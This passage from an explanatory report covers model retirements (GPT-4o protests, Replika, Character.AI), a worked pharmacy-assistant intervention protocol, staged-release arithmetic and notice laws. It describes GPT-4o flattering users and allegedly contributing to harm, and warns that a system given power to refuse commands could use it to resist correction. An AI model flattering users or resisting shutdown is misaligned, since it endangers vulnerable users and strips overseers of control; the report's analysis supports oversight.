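| As something forced or imposed | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The jump in the last row comes from 16 posts, many of which could have come from a few accounts. People who already think of the change as a question of rights may also be more likely to write "forced". Lai calls the result an association and the evidence for a threshold suggestive, but the abstract describes the loss of choice as "a key catalyst", which is too strong. The finding concerns the form the protest took rather than how much anyone suffered.

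Wu's study, from August 2026, is much larger, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, did the coding. A post could give up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and 22,879 gave at least one:

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
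| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equal replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and shared working history | 11% |

In 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions. In 42% they wanted continued access, and in only 1% they wanted compensation or another specific remedy. These numbers are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing it with one human coder's work on 200 posts. Agreement was moderate to good.

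Naito collected 150 posts and comments from the first 48 hours after the August removal, without relying on a hashtag to find them. Attachment appeared in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, which is plausible, but the two groups may also have differed in age or in how they used ChatGPT.

All three studies rely on people who chose to speak in public, and none measured clinical harm. A post such as "I can't stop crying" isn't enough to tell whether the person urgently needs help or is exaggerating for an audience.

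### Whether the newer models were colder

Many protesters thought GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this in March 2026 with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, which produced 2,100 replies. An automated tool then scored the replies from 1 to 10:

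| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the other two differences were not. In Keeman and Keeman's view, the most safety-critical result came from a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini gave worse advice than GPT-4o to a person having panic attacks.

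This is decent evidence that GPT-4o was less reliable in a crisis, but weaker evidence that users were wrong about its warmth. Keeman's own company makes the scoring tool, and no human raters checked the scores. Every model had instructions to "be warm" and scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for one to stand out. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, not the GPT-5.2 that most people had moved to by the retirement.

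The test also couldn't measure familiarity, because the user in a scripted conversation has no history with the model, no private jokes and no name for it. Someone who misses "Hugh" may have lost all of those, even if the replacement responds just as kindly to new users.

### Replika and Character.AI

Companies that sell AI companions have made similar changes. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026, half of them motivated by safety, regulation or another company's rules. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations.

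Two of the best-known cases are a change to the companion app Replika and a ban on minors at Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters.

| | Replika, February 2023 | Character.AI, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What users lost | Erotic role-play, although the companion remained | Open-ended chat, for users under 18 |
| Reason | Safety concerns and regulatory pressure | Legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide |
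| Warning | None | About a month |
| Gradual reduction | None | A daily limit that started at two hours and was due to shrink before the ban |

Replika's users could still talk to their companions, but many felt that someone else was answering. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that they called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Do and colleagues cite research by De Freitas and co-authors that found users mourned and had worse mental health after the change.

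Character.AI's approach was more careful, but some users still described the ban as "absolute hell". Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who quote this reaction, call the ban "much-needed". Without a comparable group of teenagers who lost access overnight, it is hard to tell whether the warning and the limit helped.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that the limit on teenagers' chat time would start at two hours a day and fall over the weeks before the ban. A teenager who chatted for five hours a day would have had to drop to two at once, while one who chatted for 90 minutes would not have been affected until the limit fell below that. A limit set as a falling percentage of each person's usual time would have spread the reduction more evenly, but the company would have had to track that time and explain why some teenagers were allowed more than others.

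### The case for withdrawing GPT-4o

Lawsuits allege that GPT-4o contributed to users' suicides. If the allegations are true, every extra week of access put people at risk, and OpenAI's worst mistake in August 2025 may have been bringing the model back rather than removing it.

OpenAI's admission about delusion and dependency gives this argument some support, as do the crisis scores in Keeman and Keeman's test. The protests are weak evidence against it, because a model that flatters people and agrees with their worst ideas will win devoted users who will campaign to keep it whether or not it is good for them. Naito warns that once people are attached, a company may be reluctant to make safety changes and may keep an unsafe model running too long.

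Some users reported benefits, though. In one of the posts in Lai's study, a user credits GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. If that is true, withdrawing the model could have put this person at risk too.

Death counts are unlikely to settle the question. In the US, about 14 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among 500,000 typical Americans, that would be about 70 deaths a year whatever model they used, and chance alone would often move the total up or down by about eight. A change of model that caused or prevented five deaths would be extremely important, but it probably couldn't be detected in the total. The baseline is also uncertain, because people who confide in a chatbot aren't typical.

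OpenAI also had options between leaving GPT-4o alone and removing it. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some users resented this, and it could interrupt the conversations they valued most. But if switching worked, it removed part of the danger while letting people keep GPT-4o for everything else. The safety case for retiring the model in February 2026 would then be weaker than the case for keeping it off in August 2025. OpenAI could strengthen or refute this argument by publishing how the switched conversations turned out.

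### Separating the loss from the shock

Withdrawing a model can hurt people both because they lose it and because the loss is sudden. Advance notice helps only with the suddenness. Users of the Soulmate companion app had about a week's notice of its shutdown, but most of the 58 surveyed by the researcher Jaime Banks still found the loss emotionally complicated, and many described it as a death.

Kim and co-authors tested the effect of warning people that an immersive AI interaction was about to end, in an experiment that Do and colleagues summarize. People who knew the end was coming felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, and the difference was larger for those who were more attached. This is the most direct evidence that suddenness itself does harm, though losing a companion after a year may be very different from losing one in an experiment.

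Do and colleagues looked for effects of real withdrawals. For 19 of their 30 cases, they collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to estimate what share expressed anxiety, stress, loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts, and to score the language of grief. They used three unrelated forums to adjust for wider trends.

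Immediately after the changes, users expressed more anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts, and their grief-related language became more emotionally intense. Reactions were generally worse when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, and when the company offered no practical help. The paper's summary doesn't link poor advance communication to worse reactions.

That doesn't show that notice is useless, because the study classed communication only as adequate or inadequate. Soulmate's one week of notice counted the same as a much longer warning would have. Nineteen cases are also too few to separate the effects of four risk factors cleanly. The overall increases may be too high, because the researchers included a change only if it had already provoked a documented negative reaction, except where users lost a companion completely. The software might also mistake talk of a companion's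 "death" for a personal crisis.

In Wu's data, posting about GPT-4o peaked around its February retirement, which came with 15 days' notice, rather than in August, when it was removed without notice. The notice may not explain the difference, because by February the campaign had had six months to grow and its members had good reason to think that this removal was final.

Notice also has a price if the model is dangerous, because people keep using it in the meantime. Let K be the harm of losing the model, S(n) the extra harm of suddenness after n days' notice, and a the harm the model does each day it stays available. The total is

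K + S(n) + an.

K is the same whatever the notice, so it matters for whether to withdraw the model but not for how soon. Suppose that S is 40 units with no notice and halves with every two weeks of warning. The total is then lowest at these notice periods:

| Harm per day of continued use | Best notice period |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 42 days |
| 0.5 | 28 days |
| 1 | 14 days |
| 2 or more | None |

On these invented numbers, OpenAI's 15 days' notice would be about right if each day of continued use did a fortieth as much harm as the shock of an unannounced removal. Users should have had longer if GPT-4o was nearly harmless by then, but probably less time if it was as dangerous as the lawsuits allege.

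### A withdrawal ordered by the government

The company that runs a model doesn't always decide when to withdraw it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Both returned on July 1. One of them, Claude Fable 5, came back with the jailbreak classifier described in the previous section.

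There is little public evidence of how users were affected during those 19 days. Anthropic's older models presumably remained available, so many people could have switched to one and accepted somewhat worse answers. People who had built products or working habits around the withdrawn models would have had more trouble.

Not knowing when a model will return can itself be expensive. Suppose a business loses $1,000 a day without its usual model and would have to spend $10,000 to adapt its software to another. If it knows the model will be gone for 19 days, it should switch at once and spend $10,000. If it knows the model will be gone for three days, it should wait and lose $3,000. If it doesn't know, it can wait ten days and then switch, which guarantees that it never pays more than twice what it would have paid had it known the return date. If the model is gone for 19 days, this approach costs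 $20,000, which is $10,000 more than switching at once.

A government that believes a model is an immediate danger may be right to give no warning. It can still tell users what must happen before the model comes back and roughly how long that might take.

### Slower endings and farewells

Poonsiriwong and colleagues searched posts from five Reddit communities for accounts of AI relationships ending or changing, and analyzed about 800 of them closely. People who thought they could still recover a companion often kept trying to repair it. One user repeatedly loaded archived conversations into new chats, watched the imitation fail, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who had chosen to end the relationship tended to move on more easily, but they may already have been more ready to leave.

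The researchers propose that companies make endings explicit and let users choose them where possible. Their mock-ups show a companion drawn as a cloud, so that users expect from the start that it won't last. The companion suggests a time to part, reviews what the person has practiced, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, and encourages them to use those skills with other people. A shared ceremony marks the end and makes clear that the companion wasn't a real person.

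Nobody has yet shown that a scripted goodbye would help. Some users might find it comforting, and others might find it insulting or take it as proof that the companion was a person. But "Hugh's" friend wanted only a last conversation, and even a few days' notice would have allowed one.

Naito recommends staged rollouts and a short overlap in which both the old and new models are available. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Two companies on Do and colleagues' list have taken similar steps. Inflection let users of its Pi chatbot export their conversations, and the maker of Moxie, a robot for children, released a version meant to keep the robot's basic functions working after the company's servers closed.

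How much an export helps depends on what the person thinks they have lost. Some Reddit users moved a companion to another company's model and felt it was still the same companion. One GPT-4o user in Lai's study was sure this couldn't work: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For that person, only continued access to the model would have been enough. An archive could also encourage repair attempts like the ones that the user with the archived conversations couldn't stop making.

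OpenAI offers fairly modest support. *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that losing a familiar model can be disappointing, especially for someone who used it in "stressful moments". It explains that old conversations can carry over to newer models and points to tools for adjusting the newer models' style. It also mentions "crisis support in ChatGPT", which someone upset with ChatGPT may not want to use.

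A company could test farewells and overlap periods when it next retires a model. It could give everyone the same basic notice, offer a randomly chosen half of the model's regular users a guided farewell or a few extra weeks with the model, and survey both groups a month later. The survey should include people who have stopped using the service, since those who took the loss hardest may be among the first to leave.

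## Designing an intervention that does less damage

An overseer who finds a fault in a running system has to act while people are still using it, whereas a company retiring a model can usually pick the date. A hurried intervention can easily hurt more users than the fault does.

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain's AI assistant takes prescription refill orders, answers questions and tells patients how many tablets to take. It has 40,000 open conversations, each lasting about a day. When a pharmacy runs out of 10 mg tablets, it may supply 5 mg ones instead. A patient who took one tablet then needs two, but the assistant sometimes says to keep taking one. It gives this wrong advice in 0.5% of all conversations, which is 200 of the 40,000. About eight more patients receive it every hour.

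Suppose also that half of those 200 patients have already received the wrong advice, and that the chain has 50 pharmacists on duty around the clock. Each pharmacist can take over conversations at a rate of 12 an hour.

### The steps in order

This protocol combines common engineering practices with precautions that overseers in the earlier cases skipped or didn't have. Its times are guesses at what would suit the refill assistant.

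| Step | Failure it addresses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the fault with a second source | Acting on a false alarm or the wrong cause, as Knight Capital's engineers did | 20 minutes |
| 2. List who is in the middle of something | Stranding people, like the riders on Wuhan's expressway | 5 minutes |
| 3. Choose the narrowest action that covers the fault | Cutting off people whose service was working | 5 minutes |
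| 4. Check that the action can be undone | Finding out too late that there is no way back | 10 minutes |
| 5. Apply it in stages | Sending a mistake to everyone at once, as with Cloudflare's kill switch | 10 minutes |
| 6. Watch measures tied to harm | Missing damage that the usual counts leave out | Continues throughout |
| 7. Hand over unfinished work | Leaving half-done tasks that nobody owns | Up to 3 hours 20 minutes |

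The first five steps take 50 minutes, during which about seven more patients get wrong advice. That delay is reasonable here, but it wouldn't have been at Knight Capital, which lost an average of about $10 million a minute. When harm builds up that fast, the overseer should start with a hold that is easy to lift and confirm the fault afterward. For the refill assistant, that could mean switching off advice about doses while it keeps taking orders.

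### Confirming the fault and finding who is affected

A second source is useful only if it could disagree with the first. The assistant's own log can't reveal the fault, because it records a wrong answer as a successful reply. The pharmacists instead compare 1,000 random conversations with the dispensing records, spending a minute on each. They find five wrong answers, all among the 50 or so conversations where the tablet strength had changed. This shows the overseer that the fault is real and where it occurs. About 2,000 of the 40,000 conversations involve a changed strength, and about one in ten of those goes wrong.

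Even with no errors found in the 950 sampled conversations, the error rate among the other 38,000 could be as high as 3/950, or about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That could mean up to 120 more affected patients. Lowering this limit to 20 patients would require reading about 5,700 conversations without finding an error, which would occupy all 50 pharmacists for nearly two hours while patients already known to be at risk waited. It makes more sense to help those patients first and keep checking a small sample of the rest.

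The overseer also needs to know what people are waiting for, which the assistant's telemetry may not include. Prescription records show when each patient's supply runs out. Suppose 800 of the 40,000 patients will run out within a day, including 40 in the changed-strength group.

### Choosing the narrowest action

The overseer could stop the assistant, roll it back, patch it, or send conversations to staff. This table estimates the position a day later, assuming that:

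- the older version can't read requests saved by the newer one, so a rollback makes every patient start again, and one in ten urgent patients doesn't manage to that day
- a patch takes four hours to write and test, and works
- staff take conversations in order of arrival.

| Action | More patients given wrong advice | Wrong advice still uncorrected | Urgent patients without a refill |
|---|---|---|---|
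| Stop the assistant | 0 | 100 | 800 |
| Roll it back | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Patch it | About 30 | About 130 | 0 |
| Route all 40,000 to staff | 0 | 64 | 512 |
| Route only the 2,000 with a changed strength | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stopping the assistant leaves 800 people without medicine and closes the conversations through which staff could most easily have reached the 100 patients who already have the wrong dose. Routing everyone to staff creates a 67-hour queue. Taking urgent patients first would clear all 800 in 80 minutes, but most of the misinformed patients would still wait more than a day. The pharmacists can handle the 2,000 changed-strength conversations in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

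Under the decision formula given earlier, taking over a random conversation is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a wrong answer is more than 199 times the harm of a needless takeover. For a conversation in the changed-strength group, the benefit only has to be more than nine times the harm.

The narrow option exists only because the pharmacists found a pattern in the errors. If the errors had been scattered, the overseer could have switched off dose advice for everybody and left ordering on. That would have prevented new errors, but somebody would still have had to find and correct the old ones.

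Herrmann recommends interventions that end by themselves after a set time or event, so that nobody has to remember to switch back. The refill assistant's routing rule should end when the patch has passed its tests, which is safer than ending at a set time. If the rule expired at 6 p.m., the assistant would go back to advising these patients whether or not anyone had repaired it.

### Checking that it can be undone

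On February 20, 2026, Cloudflare cut some customers off from the internet while trying to make one of its own procedures safer. Staff had been removing customers' blocks of internet addresses by hand on request, and engineers replaced this with an ordinary automated task. The task was supposed to fetch the list of blocks awaiting deletion, but a mistake in its request caused the database to return every block, and the task began deleting them.

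*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that a task at Cloudflare removed about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. Most customers were unaffected because the task worked through the list gradually. About 800 of the removed blocks could be announced to the internet again, and were back roughly an hour and a half after the deletions stopped. For the other 300, the task had also deleted the settings that connected the addresses to Cloudflare's services, and restoring those took more than four hours.

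A dry run, in which the task only listed what it would delete, would probably have exposed the mistake, because the list would have included all 4,306 blocks. The refill chain could do the same by running its routing rule on yesterday's conversations. If the rule selects 20,000 instead of about 2,000, there is an error. Saving a copy of each conversation before moving it makes the change reversible.

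### The arithmetic of staged release

If a fault occurs in a share p of uses, the chance of its appearing at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, an overseer needs to observe about 3/p uses, where p is the probability that the fault occurs in any one use. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses, that is about 3,000 uses. If telemetry registers only a share d of the occurrences, the number rises to 3/(pd), or about 15,000 uses when one occurrence in five is registered.

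Staged release limits harm but doesn't prevent it. If telemetry records one in five occurrences of a fault, an average of five people experience the fault before the overseer sees any sign of it, however rare the fault is.

Small stages are also slow. The refill assistant starts about 1,670 conversations an hour, which gives these times:

| Share of new conversations in the stage | Time to observe 3,000 | Time to observe 15,000 |
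|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 days | 37.5 days |
| 10% | 18 hours | 3.75 days |
| 50% | 3.6 hours | 18 hours |

*Preproduction Deploys* (2021) describes a typical first stage as 1% or 10% of traffic "for some minutes". That can work for a service with thousands of requests a second, but a 1% stage of the refill assistant would cover only three conversations in ten minutes.

Testing a patch on the conversations where the fault is likely to appear is much quicker. If a patch for the refill assistant does nothing, one changed-strength conversation in ten will still go wrong, so pharmacists who read about 30 of them have a 95% chance of catching the failure. These conversations arrive at a rate of 83 an hour, so collecting 30 takes just over 20 minutes. If the patch works but leaves an error in one conversation in 100, the pharmacists need about 300 for the same chance, and collecting those takes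 3.6 hours. Neither test would do much to detect new faults in other kinds of conversation, so the patch still needs a wider stage afterward.

These numbers assume that one occurrence is enough to recognize the fault, but often it takes more. Suppose 1% of refill patients complain even without the fault, and the fault raises this to 1.5%. To have a 95% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the overseer needs about 5,300 conversations. If every extra complaint could be clearly traced to the fault, 600 would be enough.

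The operator also has to choose who gets a change first. Cloudflare now starts some releases with its free customers and moves more slowly with its most critical ones. That is sensible for websites, but patients on the cheapest plan aren't necessarily the ones a mistake would hurt least. The pharmacy chain should start with people who have two weeks of tablets left, because staff would have time to correct a mistake before the tablets run out.

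### Harms that no stage can reveal

If nobody measures a harm, d is zero and no number of uses will reveal it. Release methods that compare new and old versions need a meaningful signal of quality. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) points out that typical model deployments often lack one.

Suppose the refill assistant's telemetry consists of completed orders and patient ratings. Patients who get a friendly but wrong answer may still complete the order and give the assistant five stars, so a faulty version could pass every stage with better ratings than the old one.

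Better measures take effort or time. Pharmacists can read a random sample of answers. The chain can also check when patients ask for their next refill, because people who take too many tablets run out early and people who take too few run out late. Refill timing is closely tied to harm, but the data may arrive weeks after the release.

Even faults that show up in telemetry can take a while to find. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes one that engineers at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, found more than 32 hours after installing an update. The monitoring system in the paper checks the hour around each installation for sudden failures and a 30-day window for ones that develop slowly.

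Overseers should choose these measures before the release, when they have less reason to explain away a bad result. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a release process in which each team has to define in advance what counts as success or failure, and what to do if the release fails.

### Whether staging works

The best evidence comes from large companies evaluating their own tools, mostly on ordinary software. Over eight months, Azure's monitor caught 155 critical failures early, and no bad update to the software around customers' virtual machines caused a high-impact outage. About one alarm in 13 was false. This record is strong, but Li and colleagues had no comparison group, and engineers might have caught some failures without the monitor.

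Meta's deployment system compares machines that have received a change with machines that haven't, and most releases roll back automatically if a check fails. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company cut false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two senior engineers checked 500 failures and largely confirmed the figure. The reduction matters because engineers stop investigating failures from a check that is usually wrong. But a check that never goes off would also produce no false alarms, and Meta doesn't report how many incidents its system prevented.

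A test on machine-learning models was less favorable. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a method on 13 data streams whose patterns changed over time. The method retrained a model only under certain conditions, tried each new version in two stages and rolled it back if it did badly. They had predicted that the method would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but it did. When retraining required few resources, removing the trial stages, and with them the rollbacks, improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. The method also did worse than plain retraining on a stream with deliberately corrupted data, where rollback should have helped most.

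A likely reason is that the outdated model keeps making mistakes while its replacement is being tested. The method did avoid some needless interventions. Before any real change had occurred, it retrained only an eighth to a third as often as a policy that retrained at every alarm.

In this test, every error counts equally, and retraining is "cheap" if its penalty is no greater than that for one wrong prediction. The test is therefore a poor guide to systems where a single error can put someone in the hospital. It does show that staging has a downside, and that the size of the downside depends on what happens to people outside the stage. In the refill example, those patients are talking to pharmacists, so a slow trial takes staff time but doesn't leave anyone with a faulty assistant.

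### Handing over unfinished work

A pharmacist who takes over a conversation needs to know what the patient asked, what the assistant said, and whether the assistant has already placed the order. If the pharmacist doesn't know about the order, the patient may get two deliveries or none. The 40 urgent patients in the changed-strength group should go first, which takes four minutes.

Each conversation also needs an owner at all times. If the assistant stops handling all 2,000 at once, most will have no owner for an hour or more. Instead, it could keep each one until a pharmacist accepts it, and meanwhile answer questions about delivery but not about doses.

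### Limits and defaults inside the system

Even a careful overseer will sometimes send a bad command, so engineers should limit how much damage one command can do. A speed limit does this for cars under remote control, and a limit on the number of changes can do it for software that changes records. Cloudflare's faulty task removed about 22 address blocks a minute, so if it had needed approval to continue after the first 1% of them, it would have paused within about two minutes. Tuber and Trumic say the company will add a safeguard that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly. Overseers will need a way to raise such a limit in an emergency.

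A system also needs a safe default for when no reply comes. In the San Francisco blackout, some of Waymo's cars blocked the road while they waited for a reply. A car could instead wait one minute and then pull over at the nearest clear spot it can reach safely.

The right default depends on the task. Cloudflare's software now falls back on its last working settings where it can. For the other cases, engineers have decided individually whether to let traffic through with fewer functions or to block it. If no pharmacist answers within 15 minutes, the refill assistant should go ahead with a routine order but give no dose advice, and offer the patient a phone number.

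### When a system may refuse a command

Engineers can also let a vehicle reject commands that conflict with its sensors. Senator Markey's office argues that remote assistance needs far more rigorous safeguards in fully driverless vehicles than in vehicles with a human backup. That seems right, since a human backup can brake, although a safety monitor aboard didn't prevent Tesla's fence crash.

Sensors make mistakes too. Suppose remote drivers send 10,000 commands to move stuck cars, and 20 of them would cause a collision. If the sensors detect 90% of the real obstacles and report a false one in 2% of the other cases, the cars refuse 18 dangerous commands and about 200 harmless ones. If a refusal is final, those 200 cars stay stuck. If the remote driver can override it after checking another camera for 30 seconds, the false alarms take up only 100 minutes in total. But about 11 out of 12 refusals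 would be false alarms, so drivers might soon start overriding them without looking, much as Meta's engineers ignored noisy checks.

Any power to refuse also takes some authority away from the overseer, and a flawed system could use it to resist correction. Engineers can keep the power narrow in several ways:

- The system can refuse commands to move, but not orders to stop.
- It can refuse only because of an immediate physical danger that its sensors measure directly, such as a person in its path.
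- A small, separate piece of code makes the decision, rather than the AI model.
- The overseer sees the reason at once and can override the refusal after a second check.
- The company logs every refusal, and someone outside the operations team reviews the log.

A stop order that reaches a car on a railroad crossing is a hard case. Engineers could program the car to clear the tracks before stopping, so that it still obeys the order, but a few seconds later. This exception should apply only at mapped crossings, since a general permission to stop later would be easy to abuse.

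The refill assistant faces no physical danger of this kind, so it should not be able to refuse a shutdown. The control panel could still warn the overseer, before the order takes effect, that 800 patients will run out of medicine within a day.

### Wrong interventions as a risk of oversight

Researchers on human oversight have begun to count mistaken interventions among the risks that oversight must manage. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They consider the possible harm from "inaction or incorrect intervention" when deciding whether an intervention is feasible. The most demanding kind of oversight they describe reduces the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

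They also provide a template for documenting who monitors a system, who may intervene and how. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed a possible gap in responsibility between two overseers, which is much easier to find on paper than during an emergency. These trials tested whether the template was practical and useful for planning, but didn't measure whether it reduced harm.

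### UN Regulation 156

Vehicle regulators already require a fallback for some failed interventions. *UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to cars, trucks and other vehicles. If a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a "safe state", which the regulation defines as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk".

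Some of its other requirements would be useful well beyond vehicles:

| Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The update starts only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails | Running out of what the recovery needs |
| The manufacturer checks that the update suits the vehicle's last known hardware and software | Installing incompatible versions |
| The manufacturer has a process for identifying other systems that depend on the updated one | Breaking something nobody meant to change |
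| If updating while driving may be unsafe, the vehicle can't be driven until the update finishes | Losing a function on the road |
| The user can find out beforehand what the update is for, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions may be unavailable, and afterward whether it succeeded | Relying on a function that is off or has changed |

The rule about power is especially worth copying. An equivalent rule would have required OpenAI's engineers to reserve some control capacity before they installed their telemetry service in December 2024.

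However, the regulation's duty to restore the old version or reach a safe state applies only when an update fails or is interrupted. It doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle more dangerous, as Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3 apparently did. The regulation also doesn't bind manufacturers in the United States, which isn't a party to the UN agreement behind it.

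## Telling affected people and answering for the harm

UN Regulation 156 gives a vehicle's user a way to find out what an update will change, but it doesn't give one to a cyclist in the next lane, whom a bad update could also injure. Most notice rules have this limit. They require an overseer to tell its customers, its business partners or a regulator, and everyone else either finds out from the news or doesn't find out.

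### Before, during and after

Advance notice of an intervention lets people prepare. If a pharmacy chain plans to switch off its refill assistant on Saturday, a patient who hears about it on Thursday can order early.

Telling people about an intervention while it is happening lets them protect themselves. The passenger stuck for nearly two hours on Wuhan's Third Ring Road needed to know whether to stay in the car, whether anyone knew where he was and how long help would take. A company can tell passengers these things before it knows why the car stopped, so it can write most of the message in advance.

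Notifying people afterward lets them find out whether they were affected, put things right and ask for compensation. It matters most when the harm is hard to see. A patient who took half her dose for a week has no reason to suspect a software fault unless the chain tells her. Someone in a robotaxi crash knows that the car hit something but may not know that a remote worker was steering.

Affected people also need to be told while the evidence still exists. May Mobility told Senator Markey that it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to its remote agents once a session ends. It records the agents' screens and logs their suggestions, but it deletes its logs when their retention periods end. Someone who learns two years after an injury that an agent was involved may find no evidence left to examine.

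### When a warning would help an attacker

Nobody can warn a passenger about an emergency stop that has to happen within a second. In other cases a warning is possible but harmful. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, announcing on Monday that a fix will arrive on Tuesday tells other attackers that the flaw exists and gives them a day to find it.

The company can still announce several things as soon as it acts:

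- which functions are off or unreliable
- what people can use instead
- what to do about anything the system has already told them or done for them
- when the next update will come

The operator can withhold how the flaw works and which machines are still exposed until the fix is in place everywhere. A message such as "We have switched off payments by the assistant, so please check any it has made since Monday" helps protect customers and gives attackers very little useful information. Once a flaw is public, as the React flaw was when Cloudflare changed its firewall, keeping the fix secret protects hardly anyone.

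The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach to products with digital components. Its reporting duties were due to begin on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them what they can do to reduce the risk.

### Whom the existing rules cover

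| Rule | Who must be told | When | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace rule on locking out machines | Employees who use the machine or work in the area | Before the lock goes on and after it comes off | Visitors and passersby |
| US vehicle recalls | The regulator, dealers and registered owners | Owners within 60 days of the company's report to the regulator | Riders and other road users |
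| EU field safety notices for medical devices | The device's users, including laypeople | Without delay | Patients who don't operate the device themselves, and bystanders |
| Article 20 of the EU AI Act | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and the company's EU representative; also the authorities if there is a risk | No fixed deadline | Most end users, people the system makes decisions about, and bystanders |

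The workplace rule is in some ways the best of the four. In a lockout, a worker locks a machine's power source so that nobody can start the machine during repairs. OSHA's regulation 29 CFR 1910.147, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, requires notice "before the controls are applied, and after they are removed". Employees must receive the second notice before the machine starts again.

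The regulation also requires an "orderly shutdown", so that stopping the machine doesn't create a new hazard, and requires the lock to show who put it there. The training company OSHAcademy advises employers to also explain the reason for the lockout and how long they expect it to last.

This rule protects people because of where they work, whether or not they operate the machine. An employer can follow it because it knows who is in the building. A robotaxi company has no list of the people on a street, so the warning would have to come from the car. The company could use a sign or loudspeaker to warn people that a remote worker is about to move a stopped car, much as some factories sound a signal before a machine starts.

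US recall law requires a letter to "each person registered under State law as the owner". This works badly for remote updates. Tesla filed its defect notice for FSD Beta 10.3 on October 29, 2021, so its deadline for writing to owners was December 28, about two months after most of the cars had the corrected software. By then, a letter could tell owners what had happened but was too late to warn them that emergency braking was off. The letter is even less useful for robotaxis, because the registered owner is often the company that issued the recall. Riders can look up the recall on the regulator's website, but no one is required to notify them.

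A field safety notice must explain the danger clearly and "without understating the level of risk". It has to cover risks to users, patients and other people, but the manufacturer only has to send it to users. A hospital that receives one about an infusion pump would have to decide what to tell the patient.

According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, the provider of a high-risk system that doesn't comply with the AI Act must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions", such as repairing, withdrawing, disabling or recalling the system. "Deployers" are organizations and people who use a system in their work, which excludes people using one privately at home.

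If a company repairs a hiring tool that has wrongly rejected applicants for a month, Article 20 requires it to tell the employers who use the tool, but neither the company nor the employers have to tell the applicants. Another part of the Act lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions, but this helps only people who already suspect something went wrong.

Article 20 doesn't bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will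 apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. *Article 20*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the same two dates for the duty to inform.

### Notice periods for AI models

No general law sets a notice period for retiring a chatbot, so users depend on what companies promise. In its developer documentation in 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft promised Azure customers at least 60 days for OpenAI models in general release and 30 for preview versions. OpenAI promised GPT-4o users in ChatGPT "plenty of notice" but did not say how many days.

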